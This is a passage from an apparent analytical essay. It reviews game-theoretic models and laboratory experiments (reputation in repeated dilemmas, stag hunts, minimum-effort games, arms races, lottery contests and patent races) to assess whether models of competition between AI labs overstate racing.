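Even selfish players who make no mistakes may cooperate for most of a long game if they have some doubt about each other. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proved this for a game in which both players know which round is last. In its main model, lab B thinks there is a small chance that lab A can play only tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying B's previous move.

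If A races after a round in which B was safe, B learns that A is an ordinary rational player. Both then race in every remaining round, by backward induction. A rational A therefore has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player until near the end, and B has a reason to be safe whether A is a real tit-for-tat player or is only imitating one.

An example shows why a small chance is enough. Subtracting 2 from each payoff in the safety game makes mutual racing worth 0 per round, mutual safety 1 and safety alone −2. Suppose there are 50 rounds left, B was safe in the previous round, and B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is a tit-for-tat player. B can be safe until A races and then race for the rest of the game. This earns B 50 against a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 2 against anyone else. B can therefore expect at least 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3, whereas two players known to be rational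 would each get 0.

The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on B's initial doubt but not on the length of the game. However, with these payoffs and a 10 per cent chance, the proof guarantees that a rational A will play tit-for-tat only if more than 122 rounds remain; it doesn't settle what A does after that. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so labs might well cooperate in a race over ten generations of products, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

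Cooperation can survive even if A is rational and B knows it, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A then keeps pretending not to be rational, and B pretends to be deceived, because both benefit. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who may enjoy mutual cooperation. In that case, each player must be unsure about the other, and long cooperation is then a possible equilibrium but not the only one.

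Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) by controlling whether participants could build a reputation and changing their beliefs about whether the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The results strongly supported it. Participants who changed partners after every round usually cooperated 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and those who kept the same partner for a series of rounds cooperated more.

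Reputation also explains why cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas collapses towards the end, but it can't explain high claims by people who play the traveller's dilemma only once. Kreps and colleagues' players are in equilibrium, so cooperation of this kind is consistent with equilibrium reasoning. It does contradict race models in which the rivals know each other to be rational and selfish.

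### Racing to ruin when the rival may never stop

Doubt about a rival has the opposite effect if the rival may be a committed racer. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance their technology at a constant speed until they stop. Unlike in their model of pacing, a firm that stops cannot restart. As in that model, each firm's progress reduces the other's profits, and the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is over, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

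Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that both know each other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh then find a lower and an upper bound on the frontier, the most advanced level that either firm reaches. A monopolist would stop at the level where further progress would increase its profits at a slower rate than disaster threatens them. A firm with a competitor has at least as much reason to continue, so this level is the lower bound.

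The upper bound is the level at which a firm would stop even if it believed that its equally advanced rival was about to stop. This belief makes continuing look as attractive as possible, since the firm expects to pull ahead. At that level, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping first, and neither gains by going further. Backward induction here leads the firms to stop, so its failures in the centipede game are not a reason to expect less racing. If a firm doubted that its rival would follow, it might continue past the bound.

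Even if both firms stop in time by this standard, they may have taken a huge risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. If they always split it evenly, the two bounds coincide at a technology level of 1.0, and the chance of a disaster on the way there is 22 per cent. If a lead brings a moderately larger share, the bounds are 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of a disaster is 44 per cent by the lower bound and 78 per cent by the upper.

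Slow detection makes matters worse, because a firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are still equilibria in which both stop. If detection is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they tend to go past the upper bound by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

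In the example that Fudenberg and Koh use to study trust, each firm gets 10 if both stop immediately, 1.18 if both race for ever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. When both are known to be rational, a firm is willing to stop first even if its rival takes up to 15 units of time on average to notice that it has stopped, although a disaster would occur after 1 unit on average.

Now suppose that each firm may be an irrational type that never stops racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on trust, meaning the probability that the rival is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With medium trust, rational firms may stop immediately or race for ever. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out, so two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever.

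The boundaries between the zones depend heavily on the payoffs. The first column of numbers below comes from Fudenberg and Koh's example, and the second comes from applying their formulas to less patient firms that face a lower hazard and lose more from a rival's progress.

| | Original example | Less patient firms |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rate of disaster | 1 | 0.55 |
| Growth in profits from own progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
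| Loss of profits from rival's progress | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average delay before a stop is noticed | 2 | 1.7 |
| Payoffs: both stop / both race / stop alone | 10 / 1.18 / 0.74 | 2 / 1 / 0.67 |
| Low trust (only racing) | Below 9% | Below 79% |
| Medium trust (stopping or racing) | 9% to 17% | 79% to 88% |
| High trust (rational firms usually stop) | Above 17% | Above 88% |

In the original example, firms have so much to gain from stopping together that two rational firms have at most a 4 per cent chance of racing for ever, even if each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to be rational. In the second example, a 25 per cent chance that the rival will never stop makes disaster certain.

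Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether its rival stops. In the original example with 8 per cent trust, stopping together is an equilibrium if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3. Between 0.6 and 2.3, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so both race for ever. Below 0.6, a firm is willing to stop first. If trust is under about 5 per cent, even instant detection doesn't make a firm willing to stop first.

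These results assume that stopping is permanent. A lab that pauses can usually resume, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that the upper bound then no longer holds. Threats to resume could prolong a race, but they could also enforce an earlier stop. The results also assume that the danger ends when development does. If it persists at the level already reached, a severe but constant hazard gives firms no reason to stop.

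In both Kreps and colleagues' model and this one, rational players are unsure whether they face an exceptional type. This doubt sustains cooperation when the exceptional type is a cooperator, because a selfish player gains by imitating it, but destroys cooperation when the exceptional type is a racer, because a firm that stops may get nothing in return. Misplaced trust is also harder to correct in the race, because a firm that has stopped for good can't catch up, whereas a player in the repeated game can defect in the next round. A public commitment to safety could therefore encourage restraint in a rival, but a reputation for doing anything to win could make even a cautious rival race.

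### Which explanations support the charge

The table shows where each explanation supports the claim that race models overstate racing and where it opposes it.

| Explanation | Supports the claim | Opposes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Racing pays only slightly more than safety | Safety pays more, or one mistaken racer is enough for disaster |
| Level-k reasoning | Racing requires many steps of undercutting or backward induction | Racing is dominant, or is the better reply to a random rival |
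| Concern for others | Developers care about rivals or the public | Developers want to beat their rivals |
| Reputation | The rival may be a committed cooperator and the race is long | The rival may be a committed racer |

Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one feature of a game at a time. If noise causes restraint, people should also race by mistake in games where safety is dominant. Under the logit formula, both kinds of mistake should become rarer as the stakes rise. If level-k reasoning causes restraint, choices should form clusters, and people should change their behaviour when they learn that their opponent is an expert. Restraint out of concern should survive in a single anonymous round, even when the player knows that the rival has chosen safety. Restraint for the sake of reputation should disappear in such a round and in the last round with a regular partner.

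It also helps to ask players what they expect. Quantal response equilibrium models choices rather than beliefs, as *S Equilibrium* (2023) notes, so two explanations may fit the same choices equally well but assume different beliefs. For example, a lab that develops safely because it expects its rival to do the same behaves like one that would develop safely regardless. The two would behave differently if each became convinced that its rival was about to race.

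## Games in which safety and racing are both equilibria

Several race models have one equilibrium in which developers hold back and another in which they race. Nash reasoning alone can't overstate racing in such a game, because it doesn't determine which of the two will occur. Predicting racing requires a further assumption about what the rivals expect of each other. Experiments on which equilibrium people reach, known as equilibrium selection, can test that assumption.

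### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance depends on how unsure players can be about each other's choices before they would do better to switch. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, the risk-dominant option is the better reply to a rival who is equally likely to choose either.

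The criteria select different equilibria in the earlier stag hunt (3 for mutual safety, 2 for mutual racing, 2.5 for racing alone, 0 for safety alone). Mutual safety is payoff dominant, but mutual racing is risk dominant, because racing earns more than safety on average against a rival who is equally likely to choose either (2.25 against 1.5).

A policy can change which equilibrium is risk dominant while leaving both equilibria in place. Suppose a government fines each racing lab 0.8. Against the coin-tosser, racing then earns 1.45, slightly less than safety. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a lab whose rival races gets 1.2 from racing and 0 from safety. Nash reasoning therefore gives no reason to expect the fine to work, but the fine would work if people tend to choose the risk-dominant option. Promising a cautious lab something worth more than 1.5 if it falls behind would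 have the same effect.

In the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk of doom exceeds 10 per cent. But racing remains risk dominant until the risk reaches about 18 per cent.

### Stag hunts between two players

In the first stag-hunt experiment, which Russell Cooper and other economists published in 1992, two players got 1,000 points each if both chose the cooperative option, "stag". A player who chose stag alone got nothing, and a player who chose the other option, "hare", always got 800. Stag was worth choosing only for a player more than 80 per cent sure that the other would choose it too, the same threshold as in the labs' stag hunt. Players who could not communicate overwhelmingly chose hare.

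Later results varied much more. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data on 970 participants from eight experiments, including Cooper's. Hare was risk dominant in most of the games, yet by the eighth round of those games the share of participants choosing stag ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across sessions.

They then ran their own experiment with students at Brown University, who played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, two players who chose stag got 90 points each and two who chose hare got 60 each. The table shows seven of the games. Stag is risk dominant in games where the required confidence is below 50 per cent.

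| Payoff for hare if partner chooses stag | Payoff for stag if partner chooses hare | Confidence needed to choose stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

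People chose stag more often when it required less confidence, and experience strengthened this pattern. But players did not strictly follow risk dominance. Half still chose stag in the second game, perhaps because a player who chose it alone lost only 20 points. In the game that required 43 per cent confidence, more than 90 per cent of the players in one session came to choose stag, while fewer than 20 per cent did in another. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results, since a payment method that makes people neutral towards risk left their choices almost unchanged.

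When Dal Bó and colleagues gave other groups only one game to play, players chose stag much more often. In the game that required 62 per cent confidence, the share choosing stag rose to a high level with experience instead of falling to 20 per cent. They could not establish why. An AI race is probably more like the single game, since a lab doesn't decide about 16 races at the same time. A modeller who expected everyone to choose the risk-dominant option would have overstated racing here.

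Communication can also move pairs towards stag. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of coordination experiments, reports that in Cooper's experiment coordination failure disappeared when both players could send messages but remained common when only one could. Keeping the same partner helps as well. In another experiment, 60 per cent of players who knew they would keep the same partner chose stag in the first round, compared with 30 per cent of those who would change partners.

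The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to choose stag is believable only if someone who intends to choose hare has nothing to gain from making it. Two experiments in Devetag and Ortmann's survey support him. In the labs' stag hunt, a lab that intends to race gets 2.5 if its rival is safe and 2 if its rival races, so even that lab has a reason to promise safety, and its rival has a reason to doubt the promise.

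### When the least careful player decides

The danger from AI may depend on the least careful of several labs. The minimum-effort game has this structure, and *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on it. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort, according to *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997).

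If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who went higher would pay 10 cents per step without raising the minimum, and a player who went lower would save 10 cents per step but lose 20 cents by lowering the minimum.

In the first round, 31 per cent of players chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. By the tenth round, more than three-quarters chose 1. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, nearly everyone eventually chose 7, but effort collapsed again once the cost returned. In games played in pairs, players who kept the same partner reached the best outcome, while those who changed partners after each round showed little or no trend.

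Crawford explains the effect of group size with a simpler game in which hunters get 2 each if all of them hunt the stag. A hunter who leaves to catch rabbits always gets 1, but those who stay then get 0. Joining the stag hunt is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will join is above 50 per cent. A hunter who thinks each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining should therefore join a group of seven (0.9⁶ = 53 per cent) but not eight (0.9⁷ = 48 per cent).

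Smaller differences in size matter too. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more successfully than groups of six.

The cost of effort also affects the outcome, although it doesn't change the Nash equilibria. In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) let pairs choose any effort from 110 to 170 cents. Each player received the lower of the two efforts minus a fraction *c* of their own effort. Average effort in the last three of ten rounds was 159 cents when *c* was 0.25 and 126 cents when it was 0.75, though both groups had started near the middle of the range.

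Goeree and Holt use a generalisation of risk dominance that selects the highest effort if *nc* is below 1 and the lowest if it is above 1, where *n* is the number of players. Their experiments with groups of three supported the direction of this prediction. Effort rose to the maximum when *c* was 0.1 (*nc* = 0.3) and fell when *c* was 0.5 (*nc* = 1.5).

Suppose a unit of safety costs each lab 30 per cent of what it would gain if the least careful lab became one unit safer. The rule then selects high safety for three labs (*nc* = 0.9) and low safety for four (*nc* = 1.2). In van Huyck and colleagues' large groups *nc* was at least 7, so the collapse in effort there is an extreme case. But six labs with the same cost of effort as those groups would have an *nc* of 3, also well above the threshold.

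The outlook is better if one careless lab can't undo everyone else's caution. In a related experiment with groups of nine, payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum. Effort did not collapse, and the groups stayed at their first-round median. However, Devetag and Ortmann note that the payoffs also penalized departures from the median more heavily, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weakest member.

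They conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Communication, repeated play with the same partners and information about others' choices usually help people coordinate, they argue, and are common in real life. How far this applies to AI labs depends on whether they can communicate credibly and see each other's safety work.

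### Prisoner's dilemmas without a known last round

The original safety game, a prisoner's dilemma, can also have a safe equilibrium if the labs don't know which round will be the last. If every round has the same chance of being the last, a lab needs a confidence of 2/*H* in its rival to start safely, where *H* is the expected number of rounds. The formula is the same when the last round is known, except that *H* is then the actual number of rounds.

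Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium if the labs expect more than two rounds, but it is risk dominant only if they expect more than four. For a lab that expects 2.5 rounds, safety is the better choice only if the lab is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will also choose safety.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) compares experiments from 15 articles. People cooperated more when cooperation was an equilibrium, but that alone did not make it common. Cooperation was low whenever it was not risk dominant. When it was, people cooperated more if they needed less confidence that their partner would cooperate too. Most people who cooperated did so conditionally, using strategies such as tit-for-tat or never cooperating again after a defection.

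*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) found that cooperation does not always increase with experience, even where it is an equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2014), people who had learned to cooperate in a repeated stag hunt did not go on to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Labs that adopt common standards where safety requires little sacrifice might similarly fail to hold back when racing alone becomes more tempting.

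More players make cooperation harder even if the temptation to defect stays the same. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied group size but held constant the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, defecting alone and cooperating alone. One of their three payoff tables has the same relative gains and losses as the safety game. With those payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium for any number of players if they expect more than two rounds. But their formula implies that cooperation is risk dominant only above 4 expected rounds for two players, 7 for three, and 25 for five.

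In their experiment, players could change their choice at any moment, and each game lasted a minute on average. Players cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs but only 13 per cent in groups of nine. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation. Players had so many chances to respond that cooperation was risk dominant in theory at every group size, so the criterion would have predicted too little racing in the larger groups. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, but larger groups did not.

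Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some players choose any level of cooperation between none and full. These players cooperated much less than those who had to choose one or the other, even though one might expect intermediate levels to help cautious players build trust in small steps. For labs, a clear commitment, such as completing a particular evaluation before release, may be easier to sustain than a general promise to be more careful.

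### How a small chance of hostility spreads

The players in these games know each other's payoffs. In Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's model of an arms race (2004), two states each decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Most states would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few have costs so low that they would arm whatever they expected the other to do.

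Suppose each state's cost of arming is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A state that arms against an unarmed rival gains 1 minus its cost, and a state that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses 12. If both arm, each loses only its cost. A state whose cost is below 1 always arms, so each state knows there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the other will arm.

If a state thinks that its rival will arm with probability *P*, it should arm when its cost is below (1 − *P*) + 12*P*. At a *P* of 10 per cent, this is 2.1, so states with costs between 1 and 2.1 arm out of fear. The chance of facing an armed rival is now 21 per cent, so states with costs up to 3.31 arm too. As each state follows this reasoning further, the chance rises to 33, 46, 61, 77, 95 and finally 100 per cent. In the only equilibrium, every state arms, although nine out of ten would have preferred mutual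 restraint.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar problem when they are unsure whether a rival will ever stop. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, racing can occur even if few states are hostile, because the states that fear them become dangerous too. A race model that assumes each side knows the other is peaceful would leave out this source of racing.

Messages can break the chain even if they are free to send and not binding. If a state with a cost of 5 receives a peaceful message and believes that only the hostile 10 per cent would break their word, it expects to lose 1.2 if it stays unarmed and 4.1 if it arms, so it stays unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström proved that if hostile states are rare enough, an equilibrium with messages exists in which an arms race is very unlikely. The messages only have to reassure the states that aren't hostile, so they can work even if hostile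 states also claim to be peaceful.

*Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) tested this model with participants who had different private payoffs. Communication reduced the use of strategies that lead to an arms race, even where an arms race was the only equilibrium without communication. This is direct evidence that people can use unenforceable messages to avoid a race driven by fear.

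Khan also tested a later model by Baliga and Sjöström in which a third party can provoke a conflict by sending a hostile message. Advice to be aggressive made aggressive choices more common in some treatments, but never by a statistically significant amount, possibly because players ignored the advice. A pundit who urges labs or governments to race may likewise have less influence than the model suggests.

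### Talking to and observing several rivals

If a single careless lab is enough to ruin the safe outcome, restraint takes far more trust among several labs than between two. With the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt, safety is a lab's better choice only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that all the others will be safe. In a race among five labs, it needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other four, if it treats their choices as independent. This suggests that predictions of racing are least likely to be exaggerated when many labs are close to the frontier.

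Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues in which communication also improved cooperation in repeated dilemmas with more than two players. But the labs' messages have to be credible, and a lab that plans to race benefits if its rivals slow down. Joint statements are therefore likely to do more for labs that fear each other than for labs that each want to win alone.

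Observation can make promises more credible. In stag hunts, coordination improved further when players' earlier choices could reveal that they had lied. In minimum-effort games, seeing the full distribution of choices usually seems to raise effort in small groups, though not in every experiment. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's larger groups, players could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected. Labs may know even less about each other's safety work. If inspectors could identify which lab broke an agreement, the others would have a reason to respond to that lab without abandoning restraint altogether.

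The order in which labs join an agreement may also matter. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups that started small and grew slowly sustained high effort, as long as newcomers knew the group's history. Two leading labs that first established a record of restraint might therefore succeed where an agreement among all labs at once would fail, if the other labs could not overtake them in the meantime.

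## Contests, patent races and arms races in the laboratory

People usually compete more in contests than equilibrium reasoning predicts, whereas they often compete less than it predicts in the traveller's dilemma and the centipede game. A contest is a game in which players spend resources they can't recover to try to win a prize. Economists use contests to study patent races, lobbying and competition for promotion. An AI race is similar in that labs pay for their chips and researchers whether or not they come first.

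### The lottery contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the simplest version in 1980. Spending works like buying lottery tickets, so a player who spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If one player spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins a prize of *V* with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*) and has an expected payoff of *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. Each extra dollar adds about *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² to the first player's expected winnings, so the player gains by spending more until this falls to 1. In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, so *V*/(4*x*) = 1 and each spends a quarter of the prize.

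If the prize is 8 dollars, each player in equilibrium spends 2 and expects 4 − 2 = 2. A player who spent 3 instead would expect 4.80 − 3 = 1.80, and one who spent 1 would expect 2.67 − 1 = 1.67. If neither spent anything and chance decided the winner, each would expect 4, so both would gain from restraint. People can depart from this equilibrium by competing harder as well as by cooperating, whereas in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma they can depart from it only by cooperating.

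Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment in 1989 with these numbers, and their participants spent significantly more than 2 dollars on average. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess over equilibrium was 72 per cent, and in some studies the participants lost money on average. Sylwestrzak's *Overbidding in contests* (2025) still describes overspending as widespread.

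The median is too high for a race between two rivals. Sheremeta estimates an excess of about 22 per cent for two players who each start with an amount equal to the prize and meet new opponents in every round. The excess grows with the number of players. In an experiment by Lim and other economists, it was 30 per cent with two players, 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. The table converts these results into shares of the prize, using the formula for equilibrium spending, (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², where *n* is the number of players.

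| Players | Equilibrium spending per player | Actual spending per player | Equilibrium total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 19% | 30% | 75% | 121% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 89% | 293% |

In theory, each player should spend less when there are more rivals, because the chance of winning is lower. In the experiment, players spent about a third of the prize however many rivals they had, so nine players together spent almost three times its value. Equilibrium reasoning is therefore fairly accurate for two players, but its predictions about the effect of adding more are badly wrong. If AI developers behave the same way, race models underestimate how much total spending on getting ahead will rise when new firms join.

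### Why people spend too much

Mistaken beliefs about the rival can't explain overspending in a two-player contest. If the prize is 8, the best reply is 1.66 to a rival who will spend 4 and 1.83 to one who will spend 1. No belief about the rival justifies spending more than the equilibrium amount of 2. Level-k reasoning therefore can't explain overspending. A self-fulfilling prophecy can't either, because a player who expects the rival to overspend should spend less than 2. Sheremeta notes that people overspend even when they have seen what their opponent spent.

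Random mistakes explain more of the overspending. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, so in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend only up to 40 spent 21.0. Someone choosing at random would have averaged 30 with the higher limit and 20 with the lower one. The two studies in the review that found no significant overspending also set low limits on spending. But players with a higher limit also had more money, which may have made them more willing to spend it.

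Random mistakes tend to raise the average choice in both the contest and the traveller's dilemma, because the equilibrium in each game is near the bottom of the permitted range. A higher number means more competition in the contest but more cooperation in the traveller's dilemma. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two sets of experiments may therefore come from where the equilibrium lies rather than from people being aggressive in one game and cooperative in the other.

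Mistakes in a contest also cost players little. With the 8-dollar prize, a player who spends 50 per cent more than the equilibrium amount lowers their expected payoff by only 10 per cent if the rival spends the equilibrium amount. That loss is hard to notice when players learn only whether they won each round.

Many people also want to win for its own sake. After 30 rounds of a contest for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants how much they would pay to win one with a prize of zero. More than 40 per cent paid something, and those who paid more had tended to spend more in the earlier contests (a correlation of 0.31). A player who values winning itself at *W* acts as if the prize were *V* + *W*, so *W* would have to be 22 per cent of *V* to explain an excess of 22 per cent. Sheremeta warns that some participants may have paid only because the experimenter had asked them for a bid, or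 because they were confused.

Concern about relative standing has a similar effect. Suppose a player counts every dollar the rival earns as a loss of *s* dollars. If both players do this, each player's equilibrium spending rises from *V*/4 to (1 + *s*)*V*/4. Two players who care only about finishing ahead of each other (*s* = 1) each spend half the prize, so together they spend all of it. In an experiment by Mago and other economists, 67 per cent of participants behaved as if they wanted to earn more than the others in their group. A race model that counts only economic gains would understate how hard such rivals compete.

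Other common biases should instead reduce spending. People tend to underestimate large probabilities, which should lower spending in a two-player contest from 25 to about 13 per cent of the prize. Aversion to risk and to losses should lower it too. In one experiment, participants who were more averse to losses did spend less, but even they spent more than the equilibrium amount.

### Experience and communication

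An AI race may happen only once, so it matters whether overspending is a beginner's mistake. Sheremeta found no significant difference in overspending between one-shot and repeated contests. Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the same data in a comment also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. After controlling for cultural differences between countries, they found that overspending was about 45 percentage points higher in one-shot contests than in repeated contests with changing opponents. Keeping the same opponent made no significant difference, which suggests that players spent less in repeated contests because they had learned to understand the game, not because they had learned to collude.

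The reanalysis compares 39 averages from studies that differed in many ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the number of rounds. If its finding is correct, developers who have never been in such a race would overspend more than experiments with repeated rounds suggest.

Communication has a much larger effect. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Cason and colleagues in which two contestants who could talk usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, people avoided a contest by paying the other side or by tossing a coin, often even when the toss wasn't binding. People also spent less after seeing photographs of their opponents. Contestants who overspend when they can't talk may therefore still be willing to cooperate.

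### When the highest spender always wins

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. This corresponds to an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder gets the prize. No fixed bid can be an equilibrium, because the other player could beat it by a cent. With two players and a prize of 8, each player in equilibrium picks a bid at random between 0 and 8. Any bid *b* then wins with probability *b*/8 and earns 8 × *b*/8 − *b* = 0 on average. The players bid 4 each on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

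Experiments with more than two bidders have generally found overspending here as well, but results with two bidders are mixed. In rank-order tournaments, where luck also affects who performs best, average effort is usually close to equilibrium.

### Leaders, followers and ties in patent races

The players in these contests spend only once in each round and then start again. In a patent race, they invest repeatedly and can see who is ahead. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which two firms move towards a patent in several uncertain steps. The model predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower and that the race will turn into a monopoly as the gap grows. The experiment found neither pattern. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Players who were level did invest more near the finish,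 but investment generally rose as players made progress. These results are evidence against the predicted pattern of competition, but they don't show whether players competed more or less overall than the model predicts.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with a series of prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in costs or rewards determines whether firms keep competing or one settles into a permanent lead and total investment falls. Participants responded far less to such changes than predicted, and most of the races ended with one player firmly in the lead. An earlier version by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, also reports that investment was highest when the players were close together. Noisy choice explained this better than any special desire to beat the rival.

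*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) allows a more exact comparison. Its 94 participants each ran ten races, against a new opponent each time. The first player to reach 16 knowledge points won 20 units of money, and players who tied shared the prize. In every round, a player could make no effort, a low effort that yielded 1 point and cost 0.2, or a high effort that yielded 2 points and cost 0.8. If both players made some effort, each learned from the other and gained an extra point.

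If two players who start level at zero both make a low effort, they finish after eight rounds and earn 10 − 8 × 0.2 = 8.4 each. In equilibrium, however, players who are level both make a high effort, finish after six rounds and earn 10 − 6 × 0.8 = 5.2 each, so competition reduces their earnings by 38 per cent. If one player is at least 2 points ahead, the follower gives up and the leader continues with a low effort, which wastes nothing.

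Tied players competed slightly less than equilibrium predicts. On a scale where 2 is the high effort, they averaged 1.65 in long races and 1.76 in short ones. Players separated by a small gap competed much more than predicted, as the table shows.

| Position at the start of the round | Equilibrium effort | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points behind | None | 21% | 18% | 61% |
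| 4 points behind | None | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 points ahead | Low | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 4 points ahead | Low | 4% | 45% | 51% |

The pattern was the same for wasted money. In long races that started level, pairs lost 27 per cent of what they could have earned, less than the predicted 38 per cent. The loss was smaller partly because one player often moved ahead during the race, which tended to reduce competition. When one player started 2 points ahead, the predicted loss was zero, but pairs lost 20 per cent.

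Although the followers persisted, players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. For AI, the followers' persistence suggests that a laggard may keep racing past the point where a model predicts it will give up, and that the leader may keep racing in response.

With experience, the participants moved towards equilibrium. In the groups that began with short races, the share of choices that matched the equilibrium rose from 50 to 68 per cent between the first and second halves of the session. In the groups that began with long races, it rose from 44 to 52 per cent. Moving towards equilibrium sometimes meant competing harder, because the equilibrium requires high effort from players who are level. In the groups that began with long races, level players chose the predicted high effort 69 per cent of the time at first and 88 per cent later.

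Early leads can also widen. In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) gave some participants lower production costs than others and let everyone invest in reducing their costs further. Players invested more than the equilibrium amount, and their investments increased the initial leaders' advantage. By contrast, in an experiment by Silipo that Kassab and Xie describe, players could choose to do research jointly, and some did. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as the finish approached. Cooperation also becomes rarer near the end of the centipede game and repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

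### Arming against a rival who has nothing to gain

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, designed a game in which a selfish player, unlike one in a contest, has no reason to spend anything. In each of twelve rounds, two players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could either buy one "rocket" for 1 dollar or pay 1.50 to strike the other player. A player who struck with more rockets than the other ruined the victim, who lost all earlier earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. A strike between players with equal numbers of rockets ruined both, and a strike by the weaker player ruined only the striker. In a thirteenth round, players could strike but not buy rockets.

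The striker never gained any of the victim's money, so a strike in the last round would cost the striker 1.50 and bring nothing in return. Since neither player will strike then, neither needs to arm in the round before, and backward induction predicts no rockets or strikes in any round. Yet the 114 pairs of students armed heavily and often struck. The opposite happens in the centipede game, where backward induction predicts immediate defection but people cooperate.

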